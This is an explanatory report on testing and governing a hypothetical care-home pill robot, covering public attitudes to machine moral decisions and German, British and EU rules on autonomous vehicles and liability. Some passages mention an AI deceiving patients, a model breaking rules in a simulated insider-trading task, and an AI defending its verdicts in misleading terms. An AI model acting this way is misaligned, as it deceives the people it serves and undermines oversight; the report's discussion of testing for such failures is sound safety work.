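| 6. Ask people | Have patients, nurses and ethicists judge new cases without seeing its answers | It chooses something that most of any one group finds unacceptable, or acts alone where the groups disagree |
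| 7. Supervise it | Have a nurse approve every action for three months | One attempt to deceive a patient, or more pressure after repeated refusals than the home allows |

Step 2 requires people to agree beforehand on which facts matter in each set of notes, because a system can consistently list the wrong facts. Step 3 requires many runs. If the robot presses the patient half the time on average, two sets of 100 runs will differ by 10 percentage points or more about one time in six by chance, while two sets of 1,000 almost never will. Step 7 is necessary because models that act well in a single decision may act differently over a series of decisions.

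Even a perfect result in step 2 leaves some risk. A robot that misses a crucial fact in 1% of cases still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. If it met ten refusals a day, it would make such a mistake about every ten days. The home therefore shouldn't rely on samples to rule out the worst actions, and should have the logic program block hidden pills regardless of what is in the notes.

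After any failure, the builders should fix the robot and start again from step 1, because a repair can break something that worked before. They should also repeat the tests whenever someone changes the model, its instructions or its settings. In a simulated insider-trading task reported in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at one randomness setting and 53.3% at another.

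## How people judge machines that make moral decisions

Psychologists have found that people care about who or what made a decision as well as what was decided, and that they expect different things of machines and people. For example, a patient might object to a care robot deciding whether to press him, even if it passed every test in that plan. Builders of decision frameworks mostly assume that people will judge a machine only by what it decides.

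### Whether people accept a machine as the decider

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, described life-and-death decisions to people in the United States and Canada. Some read that a person would decide and others that a machine would. Most of the experiments had about 240 participants, who rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or machine to make the choice.

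| Decision | Human decider | Machine decider |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices in a car | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the surgery case, an operation could save a boy from paralysis but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. When the operation succeeded, the machine's rating rose only to about the level of the doctor's rating when the boy died. These two ratings come from separate experiments with slightly different wording. Another drone experiment varied the outcome directly, and success raised the ratings of the colonel and the computer by similar amounts. The aversion is therefore not just a reaction to bad results, although people could still see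 one good result as luck.

Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion to people seeing less of a mind in machines than in humans. They distinguish *agency*, the capacity to think and plan, from *experience*, the capacity to feel. Participants rated the parole computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the human committee. These ratings statistically accounted for part of the gap in acceptability. In a more direct test, the surgery computer spoke in an expressive voice and claimed to have emotions. This raised its experience rating from 1.14 to 1.95 but hardly changed its acceptability (2.29 and 2.43). Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings unsettles people, which would cancel any gain in acceptability.

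Limiting the computer to giving advice, or showing that it had a higher success rate than the doctor, worked better. Of 100 people asked who should decide about the surgery, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor with the computer's advice. In another experiment, where people had to choose between the doctor and the computer, only 7% picked the computer when both had a success rate of 75%, but 72% did when the computer's was 95%. A care home that wants its residents to accept the robot would therefore do better to leave the final decision to a nurse, or to publish the robot's record beside the nurses', than to give the robot a warmer voice.

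In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the experimental literature, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) broadly support Bigman and Gray's finding, concluding that people are often uncomfortable with machines making moral decisions. But they cite growing evidence that groups who fear biased human decisions may be the least averse to machines. It is also unclear whether the aversion is specific to moral decisions, because Bigman and Gray did not compare them with ordinary ones.

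Their machines were also "statistics-based" computers, and people may see more of a mind in a language model. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that fluent language makes people strongly inclined to perceive a human-like mind, even when they know it is a computer. If so, people could become more accepting of machines' moral decisions even if the decisions don't improve.

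### Whether people hold machines to the same standard

Even when people let a machine decide, they may still want it to decide differently from a person. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 participants, who expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person for the good of many. They also blamed the robot more than the human for failing to do so. They generally thought the sacrifice permissible for a human, but blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing.

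The difference between how people judge robots and humans has held up reasonably well. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found that people in both the United States and Japan put more blame on robots that fail to intervene, though the norms they applied to robots differed somewhat. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, the usual tendency to blame people more for sacrificing someone disappears or reverses when a machine decides. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes a larger project of over 80 randomised experiments, which concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and other people more by their intentions.

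Most of these dilemmas set saving more people against doing nothing, so it is hard to tell whether people want machines to be utilitarian in general or simply prefer robots that act. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which a robot could not do nothing and had to rescue either one innocent accident victim or two people who were to blame for the accident. Participants judged the robot more favourably when it rescued the innocent victim, and a web survey of about 19,000 people gave the same result.

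Another exception, closer to the care home case, comes from research by Laakasuo discussed in Psych of Tech's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines*. It suggests that people may be less bothered when a robot disobeys orders in order to respect a patient's autonomy than when a human does. The blog cautions that the finding may not be reliable. If it is, a designer who had learned from trolley problems that people want robots to maximise good outcomes would get the case of the refused heart drug wrong.

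These differences matter most for systems that learn from judgments about people. Wu and Lin's method rewards an agent for acting as humans do, and much of Delphi's training data is about everyday human conduct. As an invented example, suppose 60% of people think a nurse should accept a patient's second refusal, but only 40% think a robot should, because they want the robot to call someone. A robot trained on the judgments about nurses would then accept the refusal, which is not what most people want from a robot. Researchers can check for this problem by giving the same case to two randomly assigned groups, one reading about a nurse and the other about a robot. If the answers differ, the designer still has to ask why. The robot's inability to tell whether the patient is confused would be a good reason for a different rule, but a belief that robots should be cold would not.

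People also expect machines to be more accurate than humans. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a representative German survey whose respondents thought human experts were wrong 20–30% of the time when predicting loan defaults or reoffending, which is probably an underestimate, but wanted machines to be wrong less than 10% of the time. In a representative survey of American drivers, the median respondent claimed to be among the safest 25% and wanted self-driving cars to be even safer than that. A care home that promises only that its robot will match its nurses may therefore disappoint people, particularly if nobody has measured how often the nurses make mistakes.

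### Whom people blame when control is shared

Leaving the final decision to a nurse makes the robot more acceptable, but it also changes who is blamed. Most of the evidence on blame comes from car crashes. When a self-driving car causes a crash by itself, people blame it more than they would a human driver in a comparable crash. When a car and its driver both fail to avoid a pedestrian, people typically blame the driver most. Awad and colleagues reported this in 2020, and Bonnefon and colleagues list three later studies with the same pattern. Bonnefon and colleagues say that nobody yet knows why the blame reverses, and they call for tests outside driving.

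People don't always put more blame on a machine that acts alone. They are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that this is because people suspect a human, but not a machine, of discriminating on purpose.

If the driving results carry over to care, a nurse who approves a robot's actions would take most of the blame, though not necessarily the legal liability, for a mistake they both missed. That seems fair if she had the patient's notes, enough time and the power to stop the robot, but not if it sent her 300 requests a shift and she had ten seconds for each. In that case, her role would reassure the home's residents, but she would be the decider in name only and would be blamed for errors she had no real chance to catch.

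A better design would send the nurse only the decisions that need her judgment, such as whether to override a refusal. It would also log what the robot showed her, how long she had to decide and whether she could have chosen otherwise, so that she could defend herself if people still blamed her.

Some philosophers see an advantage in handing tragic choices to machines, because it would spare people the distress of deciding and the blame that follows whatever they choose. This works only if the machine decides alone, which is the arrangement people like least. Keeping a person in the loop makes the machine more acceptable to people, but probably exposes that person to blame again.

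### Whether people trust an adviser that reasons from consequences

A machine that only gives advice avoids some of these problems. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, tested how much people trust such advisers in four studies with 2,604 participants in total. In the first study, 1,008 people in Britain read dilemmas along with advice from a human or an AI adviser. Some advisers recommended sacrificing one person because it would lead to better consequences, and others advised against it because killing is wrong.

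In half of the dilemmas, the death was the means of saving the others, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the people hiding with it. In the rest, it was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a room with several people to a room with one. Participants trusted the AI adviser less than the human one, were less willing to rely on it in future, and blamed people more for following its advice. They trusted advisers who recommended the sacrifice less when the death was a means, but more when it was a side effect.

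Much of this reflects whether participants agreed with the advice, since 70% of their own answers favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas and only 42% did in the others. But when Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, participants trusted the consequence-based adviser less in both kinds of dilemma.

The second study, with 1,030 people, separated utilitarian advice to harm someone for the greater good from utilitarian advice to treat strangers' interests as equal to those of people close to us. An example of the latter is giving money to a malaria charity instead of buying a guide dog for a child at one's son's school. Participants trusted utilitarian advisers less in both cases, but when agreement with the adviser was held constant, the distrust remained only for advice to harm someone. People therefore seem to distrust advisers who are willing to sacrifice a person, rather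 than everyone who reasons from consequences.

This seems to conflict with the finding that people blame robots for not making the sacrifice. One explanation is that Malle and colleagues asked about blame for a robot's own action, while Myers and Everett asked about trust in an adviser whose advice somebody else would carry out. "Expect" can also mean either "predict" or "want". Participants were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice, which shows that they predicted utilitarian advice, not that they wanted it. In the second study, the penalty for advising harm was smaller for the AI than for the human once agreement was held constant, perhaps because people had predicted that advice from the AI. The first study found no clear difference of this kind.

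Myers and Everett suggest that an AI could usefully raise options that people avoid mentioning because they fear seeming callous. It could tell a nurse what each option would probably lead to and which duties that option would break, then leave the decision to her. A designer could also increase trust by training the AI to defend its consequence-based verdicts in terms of duty, but that would mislead users about how it reaches those verdicts.

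One correct answer won't earn an AI much trust, since even participants who agreed with its advice expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human. But the 12-country study of moral advisers found that AI advice still sways people despite this lower trust.

### How much weight public reactions should have

Public reactions should not set the standard if they rest on prejudice or unfamiliarity, as some apparently do. In one of Bigman and Gray's experiments, each participant rated the acceptability of only one decider. A computer with a 95% success rate scored 2.63 and a doctor with a 75% rate scored 2.94, a difference just short of statistical significance. Most people chose the computer when they saw both success rates side by side, so its lower rating seems to reflect the lack of a comparison more than a considered objection. People also overestimate how well they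 understand human doctors, so those who complain that medical AI is opaque may be holding it to a standard that doctors don't meet.

One view is that a decision needs more than a correct answer to be legitimate. A stranger who correctly works out that a patient should take his heart drug still has no authority to make him take it. People who live under a machine's decisions can reasonably ask who gave it that role, whether they can challenge it, and whether anyone is accountable for what it decides. Its authority would depend partly on their acceptance. On this view, someone who objects to a computer deciding on parole, even when it decides well, isn't necessarily mistaken.

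The reply is convincing about who may decide, but less so about what the right decision is. Residents' consent can be a good reason to let a robot handle refusals, but it can't make it right to deceive them. It also matters whose acceptance counts, because if people who face discrimination would rather risk a machine's decision, a veto by the comfortable majority would leave them with the human decisions they fear. The home could let each resident choose between the robot and a nurse after seeing the records of both, as long as it keeps enough nurses for those who choose one.

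For the content of decisions, Bonnefon and colleagues favour an approach that looks at whether experts and the public each agree among themselves.

| Experts | Public | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agrees with them | Follow the shared view |
| Agree | Divided | Follow the experts and explain why in terms the public can understand |
| Agree | Agrees on the opposite | Investigate whether bias explains the public's view |
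| Reasonably divided | Agrees | Perhaps follow the public, after checking for prejudice and for effects of how researchers asked |

The table doesn't cover cases where both groups are divided, and they may well be divided about the patient who refuses his heart drug. Experts can share a bias too, so researchers should check both groups for bias before they use the third row to conclude that the public is wrong.

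### People who exploit a machine's scruples

People can also change their own behaviour once they know how a machine makes moral decisions. Yu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous gun that follows ethical rules. A child could disable it by spraying paint over its sensors, because the gun would treat the child as a non-combatant in need of protection and the spray can as harmless. An enemy who knew this could send a child on purpose, and this tactic would work better if the gun spared children more reliably.

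A human guard would also refuse to shoot the child, but he could walk over and take the can away. The gun is vulnerable because it has few alternatives to shooting. Bonnefon and colleagues also report that, in games played for money, people cooperate less with machines than with other people. This suggests that people may be quicker to take advantage of a considerate machine than of a considerate person, though it isn't direct evidence about sabotage.

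Yu and colleagues propose adding adversarial game theory to ethical decision frameworks. In models of this kind, the designer chooses a policy on the assumption that an opponent will learn it and pick the best response. Suppose the pill robot never pushes anyone, so a thief can simply take painkillers from its tray. He values the drugs at 10, and getting caught would cost him 20. If a nurse accompanies the robot on a randomly chosen share *q* of its rounds, his expected gain is

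10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 10 − 30*q*

The theft stops being worthwhile once *q* is above 1/3. If the nurse instead came on every second round, he would wait for a round without her, even though she would be there half the time. The home can therefore deter him without allowing the robot to use force, but only if the nurse's visits are unpredictable.

The calculation works only for opponents who would suffer if caught. The child with the paint may not think about consequences, and whoever sent him may risk nothing. Against them, a cover for the sensors, a second set of sensors out of reach or an alarm that brings a guard would work better. The designer should not make the moral rule itself unpredictable, for instance by having the gun occasionally fire on children. That might deter the enemy, but only by doing what the rule exists to prevent.

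Keeping the rules secret wouldn't help for long, because people can learn them by watching. Secrecy would also leave honest patients in a care home not knowing what happens when they refuse a pill.

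## Which decisions the law allows and who answers for harm

A care home can choose whether to publish its robot's rules, but the law limits what those rules may be. The decision frameworks rarely deal with any of three legal questions: whether the system may use a given consideration, such as someone's age; whether it may make the decision without a person; and who has to pay or face punishment if it harms someone.

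The law can allow a machine's decision and still hold someone liable for the harm it causes. In Germany, a driverless car may choose between two collisions by itself, though not by age, and its keeper (the person or company that runs it) is liable even if it chose well. Germany has some of the most detailed rules on which decisions are allowed, and part of the thinking behind them comes from a case about aircraft.

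### The hijacked aircraft

In January 2003, an armed man hijacked a small plane, circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities met his demands. Two years later, a new Aviation Security Act allowed the defence minister to have a plane shot down if hijackers meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared this provision void.

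One ground was that the constitution doesn't let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief. The court's other ground was that every human life is equally valuable and the state may not treat a person as a mere object. Passengers on a hijacked plane can't escape or defend themselves, and a state that shoots them down to save others decides alone whether they live. The court rejected five arguments for allowing it.

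| Argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| People accept the risk when they board | This is a fiction with no basis in reality |
| The passengers will die anyway | Life has the same protection however little of it is left, and officials can rarely be sure |
| The passengers have become part of the weapon | This treats people as things |
| Citizens must sacrifice themselves for the community | Even if such a duty exists, these attacks don't threaten to destroy the state |
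| The state must protect people on the ground | It may do so only by means the constitution allows |

The dignity argument did not protect the hijackers. If only attackers are on board, shooting down the plane respects them as people who make choices, because it holds them responsible for what they chose to do. Lepsius wrote in a commentary on the ruling that the question was whether the state may weigh the lives in the plane against those in the target area, and the court decided that it may not.

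The ruling concerned the state's power to authorise deliberate killing, not a manufacturer's software, so it doesn't establish that a car may never swerve into one person to avoid five. But its reasoning can't easily be confined to cases where a death is the means of saving others. Under the doctrine of double effect, the passengers' deaths would be a side effect, because shooting down an empty plane would protect the people on the ground just as well. The court nevertheless described the passengers as killed "as a means to save others", so its idea of using people is broader than the doctrine's. A cyclist in the path of a swerving car could similarly complain of being used to save others.

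### From aircraft to cars

Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission, which published 20 rules for automated driving in June 2017. Three of them deal with unavoidable accidents:

- Rule 7 puts people before animals and property.
- Rule 8 says that nobody can standardise a real choice between one life and another in advance, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical doubt.
- Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against each other, though it allows that programming which generally reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable. People involved in creating the risk may not sacrifice those who are not.

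The two statements about numbers in Rule 9 are in tension. Better brakes reduce injuries without anyone choosing a victim, whereas programming a car to hit one person instead of five means choosing a victim. Most real software falls between these cases, and the commission admitted that its members had not fully agreed.

The commission's rules were only advice. Parliament passed a binding law in 2021. According to the bill before the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, EU rules on vehicle approval still assumed that every vehicle had a human driver. The new provisions are in Germany's Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*. Section 1e requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that

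- is designed to avoid and reduce harm,
- takes into account the importance of what is at stake if it can't avoid harming one thing or another, with human life as the highest priority, and
- does not weight lives by personal characteristics if it can't avoid endangering one person or another.

The table compares these rules with the nine factors in the Moral Machine. The last column is an interpretation of the texts, since few of these points have come before a court.

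| Factor | Section 1e | 2017 commission | May a car use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | Human life first | People before animals | Yes, it must |
| More or fewer people | Not mentioned | No offsetting, but general reduction may be justifiable | Disputed |
| Young or old | Forbidden | Forbidden by name | No |
| Women or men | Forbidden | Forbidden by name | No |
| Fit or less fit | Forbidden | Forbidden as physical constitution | No |
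| High or low status | Forbidden | Forbidden as a personal feature | No |
| Passengers or pedestrians | Probably not a personal characteristic | Uninvolved people must not be sacrificed | Not to sacrifice bystanders for passengers |
| Crossing legally or not | Probably not a personal characteristic | Not mentioned in Rule 9 | Unclear |
| Staying on course or swerving | Not a personal characteristic | Not mentioned in Rule 9 | Probably |

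Four of the nine learned preferences are therefore unusable, including the one for sparing the young, which was among the strongest in the survey. The 2006 ruling held attackers responsible for their own choices, but this doesn't seem to justify a preference against people who cross illegally. A pedestrian who ignores a red light isn't attacking anyone, and nothing in the ruling suggests that he has given up an equal claim to protection.

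A German driverless car could not lawfully use the voting system that averaged the preferences of 1.3 million Moral Machine users as it was designed, because the system gives different weights to different types of people. Deleting those weights might not be enough, because a forbidden characteristic can still affect the decision through an estimate of risk. For example, if a car must hit one of two pedestrians, and a collision would kill an 80-year-old with probability 60% and a 20-year-old with probability 30%, a car that minimises expected deaths would hit the 20-year-old. Age would determine whom it hit even though nobody had given it a preference about age. Section 1e doesn't say whether this counts as weighting by a personal characteristic. A cautious manufacturer would let the car consider the speed and angle of the impact but not the pedestrians' frailty.

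So far the rule has had little chance to affect a real collision. In April 2026 no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit for this level of automation, although test projects were under way in many cities, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026).

### Why an excuse for a driver doesn't cover a program

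German criminal law has two defences of necessity. Under section 34 of the Criminal Code, an act is *justified*, and therefore lawful, if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. Under section 35, an act can be *excused* if someone commits it to avert a danger to his own life or that of a relative or another person close to him. The act is still unlawful, but the person doesn't deserve punishment because he couldn't reasonably be expected to have done otherwise.

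Suppose a driver comes round a bend, finds five people in the road, swerves and kills a cyclist. On the usual view he isn't justified, because lives have equal value and can't be added up to make five outweigh one. Section 35 may excuse him if one of the five is his daughter, but not if they are all strangers, though some lawyers accept an unwritten excuse for such cases. The 2017 commission had this in mind when it said that a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably.

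An engineer who programs the same swerve can't rely on the excuse, because it depends on pressure that she isn't under. Neither she nor her daughter is in danger, and she has months to think about a rule that will apply to thousands of cars and affect people she will never meet. The swerve would therefore have to be justified, and it is not. The constitutional court drew a similar distinction. It decided only that parliament could not declare an order to shoot down a plane lawful in advance, and left open how criminal law should treat someone who had given such an order.

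There is a good argument for having the car save the larger group. Suppose six people know that a car will one day face five of them on one side and one on the other, but not who will be where. Each has a 5/6 chance of surviving if the car always saves the five, but only a 1/6 chance if it always saves the one, so all six would choose the first rule. The court's dismissal of presumed consent doesn't refute this argument, which is that the rule serves everyone's interests, not that anyone agreed to it by going outdoors.

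But people don't have equal chances of being the one. Someone who usually walks alone would lose under this rule more often than someone who walks with a family or a school class. The argument is therefore strongest for measures that lower the risk for nearly everyone, such as earlier braking, and weaker for an instruction to aim at the smaller group. The commission's two statements about numbers come close to this distinction, which is probably the best explanation of why it made both.

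### Britain's standard for the whole fleet

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles for authorising automated vehicles. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads in Great Britain to be safer with these vehicles than without them. "Careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

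The Act does not list characteristics that a car must ignore. Suppose careful drivers would kill ten people over a certain distance and an automated fleet kills five, but the fleet's software always hits the older person when it has to choose. The fleet is far safer than the standard requires, so the comparison with human drivers would not rule the software out, though equality law or the statement of principles might. German law forbids this preference however few people the fleet kills.

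A country could adopt both rules, and each would cover a gap in the other. Section 1e does not compare cars with human drivers, so a car could treat all lives equally while driving badly. The British standard covers the total number of deaths, which matters far more to most road users than rare dilemmas do, but two fleets with the same total can distribute the deaths very differently.

### When a person has to be involved

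German law requires a driverless car to have a *Technical Supervision*, a natural person who can switch off the autonomous driving and approve manoeuvres but doesn't have to watch the car all the time. A collision usually leaves no time for the supervisor to step in, so the car decides by itself. The supervisor matters in slower situations, such as when a delivery van blocks the lane and the car could get past only by crossing a solid line. The car then has to stop in a safe place, propose a manoeuvre and send data about the situation. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data let her judge it and it would not endanger traffic.

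German law also requires the car to refuse a supervisor's order for a manoeuvre that would endanger people, and to stop safely instead. Many designs keep a human in charge on the assumption that the person will correct the machine's errors, but under this rule the machine must also block dangerous errors by the person. A care robot could similarly let a nurse stop any action but refuse an order to hide a pill.

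Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from a digital industry association, proposes that the law let a company, as well as an individual, serve as Technical Supervision. This would make large fleets easier to run. It could also be fairer to staff, since the organisation that sets the workload would carry the duty. The disadvantage is that no single employee might feel obliged to watch the screen. To address this, the law could give the company the duty but still require it to name the person on shift.

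The EU's AI Act imposes a more general duty in Article 14, which requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the system, those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every decision, but a nurse with too many requests to check could hardly oversee a robot effectively, even with a stop button.

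These duties have not started yet. They were due in August 2026 for many systems, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A pill robot that needs outside certification as a medical device would probably be subject to the later date.

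Most of the AI Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly to cars, because Article 2(2) exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle approval rules. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. For now, the supervisor's role in a German control room comes from the Road Traffic Act. The research service states that the AI Act classes autonomous driving systems as high-risk and so imposes strict documentation and transparency duties on their makers, which is misleading without mention of the exemption.

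### Who pays

German road law makes several parties liable for the same accident, on different grounds. The research service describes them as follows.

| Party | Ground for liability | What the injured person has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper | Running a vehicle, regardless of fault | That the vehicle's operation caused the harm |
| Driver, if there is one | Fault, which the law presumes | Nothing about fault, since the driver must show that he took care |
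| Technical supervisor | Negligent breach of a duty | That she was negligent |
| Maker | A defective product, or negligence | That the product had a defect |

The keeper avoids liability only in cases of force majeure, which usually doesn't include a software fault. The injured person can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The maximum for injuries involving automated driving is €10 million, double the usual limit.

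Suppose a driverless shuttle fails to recognise a cyclist and breaks his leg. The insurer pays, and the cyclist never has to find out what went wrong. The insurer may try to recover the money from the maker, but the research service reports that such claims often fail because software faults are hard to prove and access to the data is limited. The case may therefore be closed without anyone establishing whether the software was at fault. This arrangement protects victims well but gives the maker less reason to fix the problem.

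Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act requires the keeper to store data on events such as accidents, near-accidents and interventions by the supervisor. An injured person can demand the data needed for a claim. The required data include speed, position and the state of the safety systems, but not the reasons for choosing one manoeuvre over another. A builder who used an explicit decision procedure could record those reasons as well.

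The EU's new Product Liability Directive should make claims against makers easier. It expressly counts software as a product, a point lawyers had long disputed. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Germany's bill was still a ministry draft in late May 2026, according to the research service. The directive lets a court presume a defect, or a link between defect and harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is at least likely to be right. A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A car that weighted lives by age might therefore count as defective because it breached section 1e, and the victim would not have to show how the preference got into the software.

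The directive covers makers and some other businesses in the supply chain, but not a care home that carelessly uses a robot that has no defect. In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a careless act had caused the system's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames the home must therefore rely on national law, and in many cases prove that the home was careless.

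In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility for a 2019 crash between a driver and a carmaker. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot when he reached for a dropped phone. His car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict. The case shows that a carmaker can be held partly responsible even when the driver made a mistake, although people tend to blame the driver most. It doesn't show what a jury would decide about a car with nobody at the wheel, because Autopilot only assists a driver, who must keep watching the road.

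### Whether responsibility disappears

Some philosophers think that legal arrangements can't fully settle who is responsible when a machine causes harm. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it. On his account, neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that keeps learning can predict what it will do. If it causes harm, nobody had the control that would make blame fair.

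In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow asked who would be to blame if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who had surrendered. The programmers could say that they had warned of unpredictable behaviour and that the machine made its own choice. The commander sent the aircraft but didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense if it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

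The usual answer is that people can be responsible for releasing or using a machine they can't predict. A dog's owner can be at fault for letting it loose near children, even though he doesn't control its every movement. German law gives each party duties of this kind, requiring the maker to carry out a risk assessment and prove it to the authorities, the keeper to maintain the vehicle, and the supervisor to respond to its signals. Britain's 2024 Act makes a company answerable for how an authorised vehicle drives, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the car drives itself.

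This answer works for compensation. Strict liability doesn't depend on control or prediction, so Matthias's premise doesn't matter, although Pagallo's worry that strict liability discourages testing remains. The answer also works for claims that a maker was careless. If tests have shown that a kind of robot sometimes deceives patients, a maker who sells it without a block on deception can't use the defence that the particular lie was unpredictable.

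The law can provide compensation for harm and still leave nobody to blame. Suppose the maker, the care home and the nurse have all done their duty, but the robot finds a new way to deceive a patient, who dies. The insurer pays, though nobody has done wrong. Hospitals also have accidents without a culprit, but here the act looks deliberate and nobody chose it. If a nurse had told the lie, the family could have blamed her. Whether that difference matters depends on what the family needs. They can get money and an explanation without a culprit, but not an apology from someone who could have acted otherwise.

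Duties can also go unmet if nobody assigns them. A care home that buys a robot from one company, a language model from another and a maintenance contract from a third could find that each company had assumed someone else was testing for deceit. Before the robot starts offering patients pills, the home should settle in writing who tests each change, who can switch the robot off, who keeps the records and who speaks to the family.
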